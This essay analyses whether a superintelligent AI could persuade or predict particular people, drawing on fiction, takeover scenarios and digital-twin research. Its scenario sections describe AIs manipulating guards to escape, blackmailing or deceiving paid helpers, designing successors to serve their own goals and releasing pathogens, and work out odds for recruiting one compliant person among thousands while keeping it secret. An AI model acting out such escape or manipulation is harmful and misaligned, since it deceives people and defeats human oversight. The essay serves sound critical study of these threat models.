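CelestAI argues to David, a young man, that most of the attractive women at college are chasing a minority of "bad boys", and that people have lied to him all his life about what women want. It cites percentages. According to TV Tropes, the claim isn't presented as fact in the story, but it works very well on David. It works because he is lonely and has had no luck in dating, so the argument also exploits a weakness. He had also already begun a romance with Butterscotch, a pony character in the game, which gave him something to look forward to.

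CelestAI hardly argues with Lars, a businessman who helped arrange the uploading deal for the money. He gets drunk on a single virtual beer, and the story hints that the machine has put alcohol into his bloodstream. He then agrees to be uploaded. Under the rule Hanna wrote, saying the right words counts as consent, even if the person is drunk or doesn't understand them. The plot depends here on that badly written rule and on physical access to Lars's body, so CelestAI needs only ordinary insight to get his agreement.

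CelestAI also benefits from its earlier successes. As people in essential but unsatisfying jobs leave for the game, the world outside gets worse. Lars complains that his fortune has become less and less useful. Those who remain have a worse alternative to the game than David had, so the same offer becomes more attractive.

Even so, the last man on Earth never agrees. CelestAI waits for him to die and then turns the planet into computing material. Iceman thus allows for a person whom a superintelligence cannot persuade, but the man's refusal doesn't change the ending. The story shows only a few conversions in detail, and readers have to take it on trust that CelestAI won over billions of others in the same way.

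*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the fan fiction site FIMFiction, objects that no existing AI system looked anything like CelestAI, which has a single stated goal and extends it in ways its makers would reject. This is a fair criticism of the story as a forecast, at least as of 2023, but it concerns the AI's goals and leaves open whether a system with another goal, or none, could talk David into uploading. LaMDA persuaded Blake Lemoine without anyone intending it to.

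### Words that work on a crowd

The AI in Scott Alexander's *Sort by Controversial* (2018) has no information about any individual. Reddit, a discussion site, lets readers sort posts by controversy, and a programmer called Shiri uses this feature to train a network to predict controversy. In Alexander (2021), an audio version of the story, the narrator says Shiri tested the network on an archive of 1.7 billion comments before her colleagues tried it on themselves. The network produces "Scissor statements", which seem obviously true to some people and obviously false to others. The term has since spread beyond the story, and LessWrong's *scissors statements* defines one as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreements.

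The blog Boing Boing quotes the scene in which four programmers fall out over such a statement about how to design their software. The narrator and Blake think the idea is plainly stupid, while Shiri and David think it makes perfect sense and is more or less what the company is already doing.

A machine that can start this quarrel may not be able to steer any particular person in it. The most divisive statement is one that half of a group accepts and half rejects, so someone who knows only that about a statement has even odds of guessing which side a particular programmer will take. To get Pohl's signature, an AI would want a message to which her reaction is as predictable as possible. In Alexander's story, the persuasive language is produced without modeling individual people, and the damage described is to groups.

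### Scenarios offered as arguments

Some of the same people also write scenarios meant as arguments about the real future. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, both scenarios give the AI social skills but do not rely on those skills alone.

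In Bostrom's takeover story, an AI that researchers have isolated might manipulate its guards into giving it an internet connection, or it might escape by hacking. He also retells a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs molecules, orders the ingredients from laboratories by email and needs a person to mix them. Anyone with an internet connection will do, and the AI may pay, blackmail or deceive them. If one person refuses, it can try another.

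That freedom to choose greatly raises the AI's chance of success. Suppose an AI makes the same request of 5,000 people, and each has a 0.1% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 99.3%. The AI doesn't need to model any of them individually. The calculation assumes that nobody who refuses warns the others or calls the police, so the weak point of such a plan is secrecy.

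In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AI agents. In one of the two endings, the company finds signs that its latest system, Agent-4, is working against it, but keeps going. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Officials come to depend on Agent-5 partly because it is charming and politically skilled, but also because it is extremely useful and they fear that China will overtake the United States if they stop. The AIs eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons, which they can do without persuading anyone.

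Sable escapes the control of the company that built it, acquires money, and gets people to work for it without knowing what they are working for. It releases a virus that causes cancer in many of the people who catch it. People then give AI more and more computing power in the hope of a cure. Sable therefore gains cooperation most effectively by creating a need and offering to meet it, which works whatever a person's character, because people with cancer want treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one way events could go and expect the real details to be different.

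One way to see how far each plot relies on persuasion is to suppose that the AI could never change anyone's mind by talking.

| Work | What would be left of the plot |
|---|---|
| *The Gentle Seduction* | Nearly everything, because she changes her mind by trying things |
| *The Gentle Romance* | Most of it, though the hero would lose the conversations he enjoys and the advice he follows |
| *Failed Utopia #4-2* | Everything, because the AI never needs consent |
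| *Friendship Is Optimal* | The sick and desperate would still go, but David and most of humanity might stay |
| *Sort by Controversial* | Nothing, because the statements are the whole threat |
| Bostrom's takeover story | An escape by hacking, and paid helpers |
| *AI 2027* | Useful systems that governments adopt out of rivalry, perhaps more slowly |
| Sable | The money, the virus and the demand for a cure |

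*Friendship Is Optimal* is the only one of the eight scenarios that needs an AI to persuade one person after another. Showing that nobody can be talked into a decision like David's would seriously weaken that story but do little to weaken Bostrom's or Sable's. Those two would work much the same without superpersuasion, so an advocate can't use them as evidence that it is possible.

### The speech that nobody can write

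If a story's AI wins somebody over with a speech beyond any human being's ability, the writer can't compose that speech. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, ran into the general problem early in his career when he proposed a story about a human being with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

Authors have found several ways to avoid writing out the persuasion itself. Alexander describes the effects of the statement about software but never gives its wording. The AI in *Failed Utopia #4-2* says that it knows all of Grass's arguments in advance, so Yudkowsky doesn't have to write a debate between them.

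Iceman sometimes reveals a plan only after it has succeeded. After a miserable first month in the game, Lars learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed being a pony. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the change, and it stares at him until he realises that it did. The scene makes CelestAI seem to have great foresight, but Iceman only had to decide what Lars would want and then say that CelestAI had planned it.

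When an author does include the AI's words, readers can judge them. CelestAI's comments to David about dating are like those people post on internet forums every day. They might well persuade a lonely young man, but would leave most others unmoved. They are disappointing as an example of superhuman persuasion, though a defender can reply that the most persuasive words for David need not impress anyone else.

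Alexander's narrator makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *Sort By Controversial* (2019), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. He tells readers that "don't let it manipulate you" is easy to say if they have never met a really bad Scissor statement. Someone under its influence, he says, would just think the other side was wrong. This is psychologically realistic, since people seldom notice that they have been manipulated. But it also means that readers can't test the story, because if a sample statement doesn't provoke them, the narrator can always say it was not one of the bad ones.

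The missing speech is not evidence against a scenario, because an author who can't write it will leave it out whether or not such a speech is possible. The scene in which the guard opens the door or the student agrees to upload is not evidence for the scenario either, because the author chose that outcome.

### The chess player's defence

Yudkowsky has a well-known answer to the complaint that nobody can say how the AI would win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he considers a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a much weaker player. A spectator can be confident that Kasparov will win without being able to predict his moves. If she could predict them all, she would be as good at chess as he is. Similarly, she might expect a superintelligence to get what it wants without being able to say how.

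This is a sound way to reason about chess, and the Elo system that chess federations use shows why. It gives each player a rating calculated from past results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics. All the information is in *d*, which comes from games that somebody has actually played.

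#### A record of wins

Calculating *d* requires results. A brilliant physicist who has never played chess has no rating, and a spectator who bet on her because of her intelligence would probably lose to anyone backing a club player. Someone who applies the defence to persuasion therefore needs a record of persuasion, and general cleverness or success at mathematics or programming can't replace it. The record would have to include attempts on people with good reasons to refuse and count the failures.

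The stories can't provide this record, because their writers decide every result. Evidence about real persuaders could provide part of it, especially if it showed that results with reluctant people improve steadily with skill. If the most and least skilful human persuaders did about equally badly with reluctant people, a superintelligence's greater skill would be weak evidence of what it could achieve.

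A supporter of the defence can fairly object that nobody could have recorded a superintelligence's wins, because no superintelligence exists. Chess programs were in a similar position before they first beat the world champion, but they had already played many games against weaker opponents under the same rules, so observers could follow their improvement. A forecast about persuasion could rest on a similar trend among existing systems, if the tasks resembled the one in the story.

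#### A game that can be won

Even a superintelligence may be unable to get its way in some conversations, just as a world chess champion with only a king left can't checkmate a beginner, because a king alone cannot give check. The guard in Armstrong's story switches off any AI that threatens her, so no threat will succeed, and Pohl can delete the supplier's messages unread. Unlike a chess player, who has to keep making legal moves until the game ends, a listener can usually leave.

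The defender's best reply is that a superintelligence wouldn't have to attempt a persuasion that was bound to fail. It could approach a different guard, wait until Pohl's usual supplier had let her down, or break into the computer instead of persuading anyone. This is a strong reply. Someone can expect a superintelligence to succeed without expecting it to use a particular method, just as Kasparov's supporters can expect him to win without expecting him to do it by sacrificing his queen on the twentieth move.

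The more routes an AI has, the more reasonable it is to expect that one of them will work, but the less anyone can conclude about a particular route, such as persuading one chosen person. Bostrom's takeover story can use the chess defence for its general claim because its AI has several other superpowers to fall back on. A story in which everything depends on one guard who has resolved to say no still needs evidence that people like her can be persuaded.

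## How well can one person's behaviour be predicted from data?

A scenario in which an AI persuades one reluctant person assumes that the AI has an accurate model of that person. Since 2024, researchers have tested such models by giving a language model a file on a real person, telling it to answer questions as that person would, and comparing its answers with the person's own. They call the prompted model a generative agent or a digital twin. Although these names suggest a simulation of the person, the tests compare only answers.

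### The study of 1,000 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The interviewer asked about childhood, family, work, money and politics, and made up its own follow-up questions. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then read each participant's transcript and predicted that person's answers to 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. Its predictions were correct 68.85% of the time.

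The participants took the survey again two weeks later and repeated only 81.25% of their own answers. Park and colleagues therefore divide one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with his or her own answers two weeks later).

The result is 0.85. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this is not a raw rate of agreement, although "85% accurate" is easy to read as one.

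In a later revision, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer Anthropic model, and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something in the interview. They also tried giving the model a participant's answers to other survey questions. The last column below shows the average prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, for five games that participants played for real money.

| What the prediction used | Survey answers right | Normalised accuracy | Error in the games |
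|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | about 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Basic demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1 | 0.21 |

Normalised accuracy makes weak models look better than they are, because even random guessing scores 0.44. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between demographic guesswork and the person's own consistency the full file closes, which is (72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4), or about 65%. This is a real achievement for two hours of talk and a questionnaire. However, three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, so tests by other groups are especially valuable.

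### Why inconsistency limits accuracy

Suppose that Ingrid Pohl, the hospital administrator, is undecided about a yes-or-no question and has an 80% chance of saying yes on any given day. The best prediction is "yes" every time, which will be right 80% of the time. Nobody can predict her answers more accurately without knowing what sways her on the day.

If her two answers are independent, they match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a perfect model of her would have a normalised accuracy of 0.80 / 0.68, or 1.18. A score of 1 is a useful benchmark, but not the maximum. GPT-4o scored 1.05 on whether a participant's mother had worked while they were growing up, a question the interview had also asked.

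Whether more data would help depends on why Pohl wavers. If she says no after bad night shifts, adding her rota to the data would improve the forecast. If her wavering doesn't depend on anything anyone could record, neither more data nor better modelling will help.

The limit is also tighter for forecasts further ahead. On 108 of 131 questions, Park's participants answered more consistently over two weeks than Americans in earlier research did over two years. A forecast of what Pohl will think in two years has to allow for changes of mind that a two-week test hardly picks up.

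### Good averages and missed individuals

If half the staff at Pohl's hospital answer 3 on a seven-point scale and the other half answer 5, a model that predicts 4 for everyone gets the average exactly right. Each prediction is off by one point and the largest possible error is six, so the model scores 0.833 on a common measure of accuracy. But it predicts nobody's answer correctly and does not distinguish between any two members of staff.

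A person's answer can be written as *μ* + *d*, where *μ* is the group's average and *d* is how far her answer differs from it. These differences cancel out across the group, so a model that has learned only *μ* can look accurate even if it predicts nothing about any individual's *d*.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, looked for *d* using *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset in which over 2,000 Americans spent an average of 2.42 hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. Twins built from this dataset had done well in an early test, with an accuracy of 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the human retest figure, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury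 goods, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes chosen in advance.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. It would be 1 if the twins reproduced the differences between people perfectly and 0 if they missed them. A correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The 500 answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did.

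The group averages were also off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten people.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) later found the same problem when it tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. Many models gave estimates close to what one would guess for anybody, so their low average error was not evidence that they could tell individuals apart. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits.

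#### What more data can do

Relevant data about a person can help a model predict that person's answers rather than a generic respondent's. In Park's revised study, the model that had only demographic facts matched a generic respondent 75% of the time and the actual participant 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic respondent 64% of the time and the participant 73% of the time.

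In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues. They built twins of 500 people from a German household survey, using up to 766 answers per person, and tested them on 183 other questions. Their best correlation was 0.590, which accounts for about 35% of the variation between people. The same model reached only 0.299 with basic demographic facts.

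The difference is probably mainly due to the kinds of questions asked. Kinzinger and Hartmann set aside a random fifth of the questions from one survey, so a twin's file often contained something closely related to the answer. Many questions were about migration, housing or employment, and fewer than 4% were about attitudes, values or personality. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that the participants had not met in the earlier survey. A supplier trying to predict how Pohl will react to a new kind of offer is in the same position as Peng and colleagues.

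More of the same data soon adds little accuracy. In the German study, the last quarter of the answers raised the average correlation by only 0.006. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points. They found that an interview directly contains the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answers to another four. For the remaining half, a longer interview would help only if it covered new topics.

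### Why acts are harder to predict than answers

The games in Park's study are a better guide to the superintelligence scenarios, because participants had to do something that cost them money. In one game they chose how much to give to another person, and in others they decided whether to trust or cooperate. Predicting the average choice for every participant gave an error of 0.28. None of the models did clearly better, whether they were given a participant's age and politics or the whole interview.

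The first version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.66, which made the games look more predictable. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated this correlation across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that people in general are more generous in one game than in another. Across people within a single game, the correlations for GPT-4o given the interviews were between 0.03 and 0.12, so the model could hardly tell generous participants from ungenerous ones.

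The participants' choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21 on average, so their first choices predicted their second ones better than any of the models did. Inconsistency therefore doesn't explain the models' failure, and the interviews had missed something stable about each person.

Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not show how they behave when money or reputation is involved. Using an interview to predict survey answers means using one self-description to predict another. Someone who calls herself generous in an interview will probably say the same in a questionnaire, and neither answer requires her to give anything away.

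The models also tended to play too rationally, choosing what would earn the most money more often than people do. Richer files did not correct this. Another model, trained on the participants' own responses, was too generous instead and gave nearly everyone the same answer. Both results suggest a need for better modelling as well as different data.

Predicting a single decisive act, such as whether a guard will open a door, involves difficulties that the games do not have. A model can miss a quarter of the questions in a survey and still do well, but it has only one chance to predict what the guard will do. The guard's choice may also depend on who is asking, how tired the guard is or what happened an hour before.

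#### Rare choices

Suppose that 10 guards out of 10,000 would open the door if asked. A very good model identifies 9 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, about 100 guards. Only 9 of the 109 guards it flagged, or about 8%, would open the door, so even this model would usually be wrong about a guard it had flagged.

The list would still help an AI that could choose its target, because a guard on the list is about 80 times as likely to agree as a guard picked at random.

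#### Models trained on choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the model Centaur in *Centaur* (2024), published in Nature in 2025. They built it by training Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on about 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that this training improved the model's predictions of choices by people who were not in the training data, and that the improvement carried over to new tasks.

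Centaur is good evidence that better modelling can improve predictions of behaviour. But it predicts small, repeated choices in a laboratory, where a participant's earlier moves are often a good guide to the next one. Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe a follow-up by Binz's group, which found that telling an ordinary chat model to play a particular person did not improve its predictions of individuals in such experiments.

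Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to this interpretation. The dispute matters only for scenarios in which the system must simulate the person, not just forecast their behaviour.

### Predicting how lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge, social scientists held a large contest to predict what would happen to individual people. Matthew Salganik and colleagues described it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The contest used data from a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables about the families, collected by the time the child was nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's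 school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

The organisers scored each team on families whose outcomes it had not seen:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables a researcher had chosen in advance, so the thousands of extra variables and the teams' more elaborate methods added little accuracy.

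Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed some of the families to find out why, and published the results in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They distinguish errors in learning from errors that no method could have avoided with the data available. The first kind occurs when there are too few cases to reveal a pattern, so more families or a better algorithm would help. The second occurs when the data lack something important, either because the study didn't ask about it or because it hadn't happened yet. Better questions would fix some of these errors, but a questionnaire given to a nine-year-old's parents can't record an event that will disrupt the child's schooling at thirteen.

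Savcisens and colleagues (2024) have since greatly reduced the shortage of cases by using Danish state records on about six million people in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of dated events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of address, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Among people aged 35 to 65, it predicted who would die within the next four years better than the existing methods they compared it with.

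This is progress on predicting life outcomes, though the two results are not directly comparable. Fatal illness often appears in medical records before death, whereas a family's eviction may follow an argument with a landlord that nobody wrote down. Predicting death also mostly means ranking people by risk. A model may correctly estimate that one group is ten times as likely to die as another, yet be unable to identify which members of that group will die. And death is not usually a decision, so success in predicting it is weak evidence that a model could predict whether Pohl will sign a contract.

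### Are present models a lower bound?

An optimist about prediction can reply that these results are only a lower bound, because nobody has given a model everything there is to know about a person. Park's participants talked for two hours, while Pohl's supplier has ten years of her messages. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a record of someone's everyday computer use allows accurate predictions of what they do later. Such a record would contain behaviour as well as self-description, and predicting how people play the games seems to require both.

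Models are also improving. On the survey, Opus 5.5 was between 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o, depending on what information about the participants was provided. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chiron, a model trained specifically for this task, predicts individuals up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose models. This figure comes from the paper's own evaluation. It is a relative gain, so its importance depends on the starting point. For example, a correlation of 0.20 would rise to only about 0.26.

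Ordinary chat models may be worse at predicting people because of how they are trained. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, Binz's group found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it behave less like people. If so, tests that use chat models underestimate what the models' makers could achieve by training for prediction instead.

The optimist is right that today's scores don't limit how well a superintelligence could predict people. It is harder to say how much better it could do, and improvements so far are uneven. GPT-4o's answers vary more between runs than those of Opus 5.5. After Park and colleagues corrected for this variation, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey, so the newer model may be more consistent rather than better at predicting people. In the games, it did not consistently do better than GPT-4o. Longer reasoning did not help either.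 In a trial with 64 participants, Opus 5.5 was right 72.4% of the time whether it wrote an average of 134 or 1,661 tokens (words or parts of words) per call.

Persuading Pohl would also require predicting how she would respond to different messages. Park and colleagues came closest to testing this with five experiments in which different participants read different material. The models predicted well which experiments would have large effects and which small ones, but the best-informed version overestimated their size by a median factor of 4.9. The effects were also differences between groups, since nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to both versions of the material at the same moment.

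A superintelligence could try to estimate the missing response from data about other people, as Centaur does for a new participant. This should work best for choices that many people have faced and that Pohl has faced often, such as whether to renew an ordinary supply contract. The estimate should be least reliable for a request that neither she nor anyone like her has ever received, such as a superintelligence asking its guard to let it out.

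## What would unlimited computation add?

Some stories give a system unlimited computation to make up for what it needs to know about a person but cannot learn. It seems that such a system could calculate whether Ingrid Pohl, the hospital administrator, will sign the supply contract. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace presented an early version of this idea in his *Essay on probabilities* (1814), which described an intelligence for which nothing would be uncertain and which would see the future as clearly as the past.

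### Laplace's three assumptions

Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature, knows where everything is at one instant, and can analyse all these data. Unlimited computation would give a machine only the power of analysis. Exact laws and complete knowledge of the present are separate assumptions.

Suppose Pohl told her sister by phone last Tuesday that she was thinking of leaving her job, and nobody recorded the call. A machine with unlimited computation could list every conversation two people can have in ten minutes. The real one would be on the list, but the machine couldn't identify it.

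Computation can sometimes make existing records readable. If Pohl encrypts her messages in the ordinary way, a machine with unlimited computation could try every key and read them, though it could not read a message she never wrote.

The laws are also missing. In Pohl's case, these would be the rules by which her brain turns a supplier's message into a decision, and neuroscientists don't yet know which biological details such rules would have to include.

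Laplace's own example shows what calculation can do when the other two assumptions nearly hold. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would change its path and, after what Laplace calls "immense calculations", predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in April 1759. Unlike Pohl's supplier, Clairaut had mainly calculation left to do, because he already had the law of gravity and good observations of the planets.

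### An ideal reasoner

Theorists have good reason to assume unlimited computation, because it lets them ask what the best possible reasoner would conclude from its evidence, however long the reasoning took. A well-known example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

*Dreams of AIXI*, a post on LessWrong, explains that AIXI considers every computer program that correctly reproduces everything it has observed. It gives a program of *l* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, so a program counts about a thousand times as much as one that is ten bits longer. AIXI predicts the future by averaging the programs' predictions using these weights, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

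AIXI still has to learn about the world from observation. If two programs of equal length reproduce all of Pohl's messages, but one predicts that she will sign and the other that she will refuse, AIXI gives them equal weight. Unlimited computation lets AIXI work out everything her messages imply, but it remains uncertain about the rest.

A superintelligence in the sense used here obeys physical law, so it can't have unlimited computation. Assuming unlimited computation is still useful for finding limits, because a task that would be impossible even then is impossible for any real system. Heninger and Johnson use the assumption this way.

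The fact that AIXI could do something does not imply that a physical machine could. *Dreams of AIXI* comes close to making this inference. The post argues that our descendants' machines will approach the limits of intelligence, that such machines must simulate whole universes, and that we therefore almost certainly live in a simulation. A commenter replies that no universe with physics like ours has the memory or the time for AIXI's search. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible programs of *n* bits, so about 10<sup>90</sup> programs have a length of only 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

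### Ten years of messages and one brain

A rough calculation shows that Pohl's messages contain far too little information to describe her brain. Suppose she wrote 5 million words in ten years, or nearly 1,400 a day, and each word carries 10 bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so ten bits can pick out one word from about 1,000 equally likely ones. Her messages then contain 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph.

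A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which pass signals at junctions called synapses. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a model with 600 synapses per neuron and puts the real number five to ten times higher. That implies 260 to 520 trillion synapses in the whole brain. How much information they contain depends on what a description of them has to include.

| Assumption | Bits in the synapses | Multiple of Pohl's messages |
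|---|---|---|
| One bit per synapse, such as strong or weak | 2.6–5.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 5–10 million |
| 37 bits per synapse, enough to name any of the 86 billion neurons as its target | 1.0–1.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 190–380 million |

Both rows are crude. They omit the brain's chemistry and current activity, but they also count many details that don't affect anything Pohl does.

In neuroscience, an emulation is a model that reproduces the causal processes inside a brain. An emulation of Pohl's brain would be a simulation of her in the sense used here. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one, because a diary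 contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

#### What people have in common

Nearly everyone gets tired at night and dislikes insults, so a system can learn this from other people's writing, and the supplier doesn't need to work it out from Pohl's messages. General knowledge of people therefore makes up for much of the missing information about an individual, which may be why a model with 14 demographic facts did almost as well in Peng's tests as one with 500 answers.

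Biology gives another reason to think the gap is smaller than the table suggests. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it cannot specify hundreds of trillions of synapses one by one. It must instead encode general rules of growth, most of which Pohl shares with everyone else. But this also means that much of the detail in her brain comes from her own experience and from chance, which cannot be learned by studying other people.

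How much of that detail matters depends on the question. Making a copy of Pohl with her memories would take a great deal of it. Predicting whether she signs only takes a yes or no, and a single message in which she complains about her present supplier could help more than a million words on other subjects. A system with unlimited computation would make the best possible use of that message, but computation couldn't replace the message if the system didn't have it.

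### A game of pinball

Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference is our ignorance. Chaos theory is consistent with his view, but it shows that in some systems even the slightest ignorance soon ruins a forecast.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a case with exact laws and easy calculations. A ball rolls without friction among three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two disks is 5 cm. Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart.

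1. The two paths meet the disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
2. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other.
3. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5. *Statistical Characterization of Erratic and Chaotic Processes through Their Extrema I. Thermodynamics*, a physics paper from 2026, gives the same approximate rate for the three-disk system.

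After *N* bounces, the uncertainty is at least 5<sup>*N*</sup>*d*. An initial uncertainty of 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than a disk's radius, so if one path leads to the centre of the next disk, the other misses the disk.

Better measurement helps very little. The number of bounces before the uncertainty reaches 2 cm is

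*N* = ln(2 cm / *d*) / ln 5.

With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, an observer loses track of the ball on the fourth bounce. With atomic precision, which is a million times better, she loses track of it on the twelfth. Improving the measurement a millionfold always adds about 8.6 bounces (ln(1,000,000)/ln 5).

The observer can't continue this improvement indefinitely. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, which ruins the forecast after a similar number of bounces. A full quantum calculation would give only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

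More computing power would not correct the forecast. Heninger notes that anyone could trace the ball's path with a ruler and compass, so a faster computer would only produce the same wrong forecast sooner. Unlimited computation would remove rounding errors, but it would leave the other sources of uncertainty that Heninger and Johnson list, which are imprecise instruments, untested theories and outside disturbances.

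### Chaos in the brain

This applies to Pohl only if her brain behaves like the pinball machine. Heninger and Johnson reviewed the evidence in *Chaos in Humans* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

| What researchers studied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Single neurons of squid, sea slugs and lobsters | Steady, regular or chaotic activity, depending on conditions, some of them far from natural |
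| Connected neurons from the guinea pig's brain stem | Clear chaos, with uncertainty doubling every 5 to 10 milliseconds |
| The retinas of salamanders and humans | Regular responses to slow flashes of light, and chaotic ones above 15 flashes a second |
| The neurons that process smell in rabbits | Chaotic activity at rest, and regular activity when the rabbit recognises a smell |
| Electrical activity of the whole human brain (EEG), normally | Disputed: either chaos or noise |
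| EEG during an epileptic seizure | Clear chaos, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds |

The EEG results matter most for human behaviour, and they are the least clear. An EEG electrode records from millions of neurons at once. Some papers report signs of chaos in normal readings, while others show that certain kinds of noise would produce similar signs. Heninger and Johnson argue that either chaos or noise would be a serious obstacle to prediction.

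They also leave open whether uncertainty grows all the way from atoms to behaviour. Chaos may amplify it at one scale and averaging may cancel it at the next, as in a gas, where the pressure is steady although the molecules collide chaotically. If the brain averages out its smallest fluctuations, the important uncertainty would come from outside the brain, where someone else might be able to control it.

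If uncertainty about the whole brain always doubled every half second, measuring its state a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only 10 seconds. But that rate comes from seizures, when brain activity is simpler and more uniform than usual. Nobody has shown that it applies to an administrator reading a contract.

Heninger and Johnson nevertheless conclude that completely predicting or controlling a human brain is impossible. They argue that complete control would require inputs more than once a second, including microscopic inputs at some places inside the brain. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second.

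This is plausible as a claim about every detail of a brain's activity, but its implications for a person's decisions are less clear. Pohl gives the same answer every time someone asks her name, although her neurons never fire in exactly the same pattern twice.

#### Stories seldom need complete prediction

A system that wants Pohl's signature has to predict whether she will sign, not how her pen will move. The player in Newcomb's problem has reason to take one box even if the being is right only slightly more than half the time. Even the threat to copy the guard doesn't require each copy to keep matching her, since a copy whose thoughts had diverged from hers could still wonder whether it was the guard or a copy.

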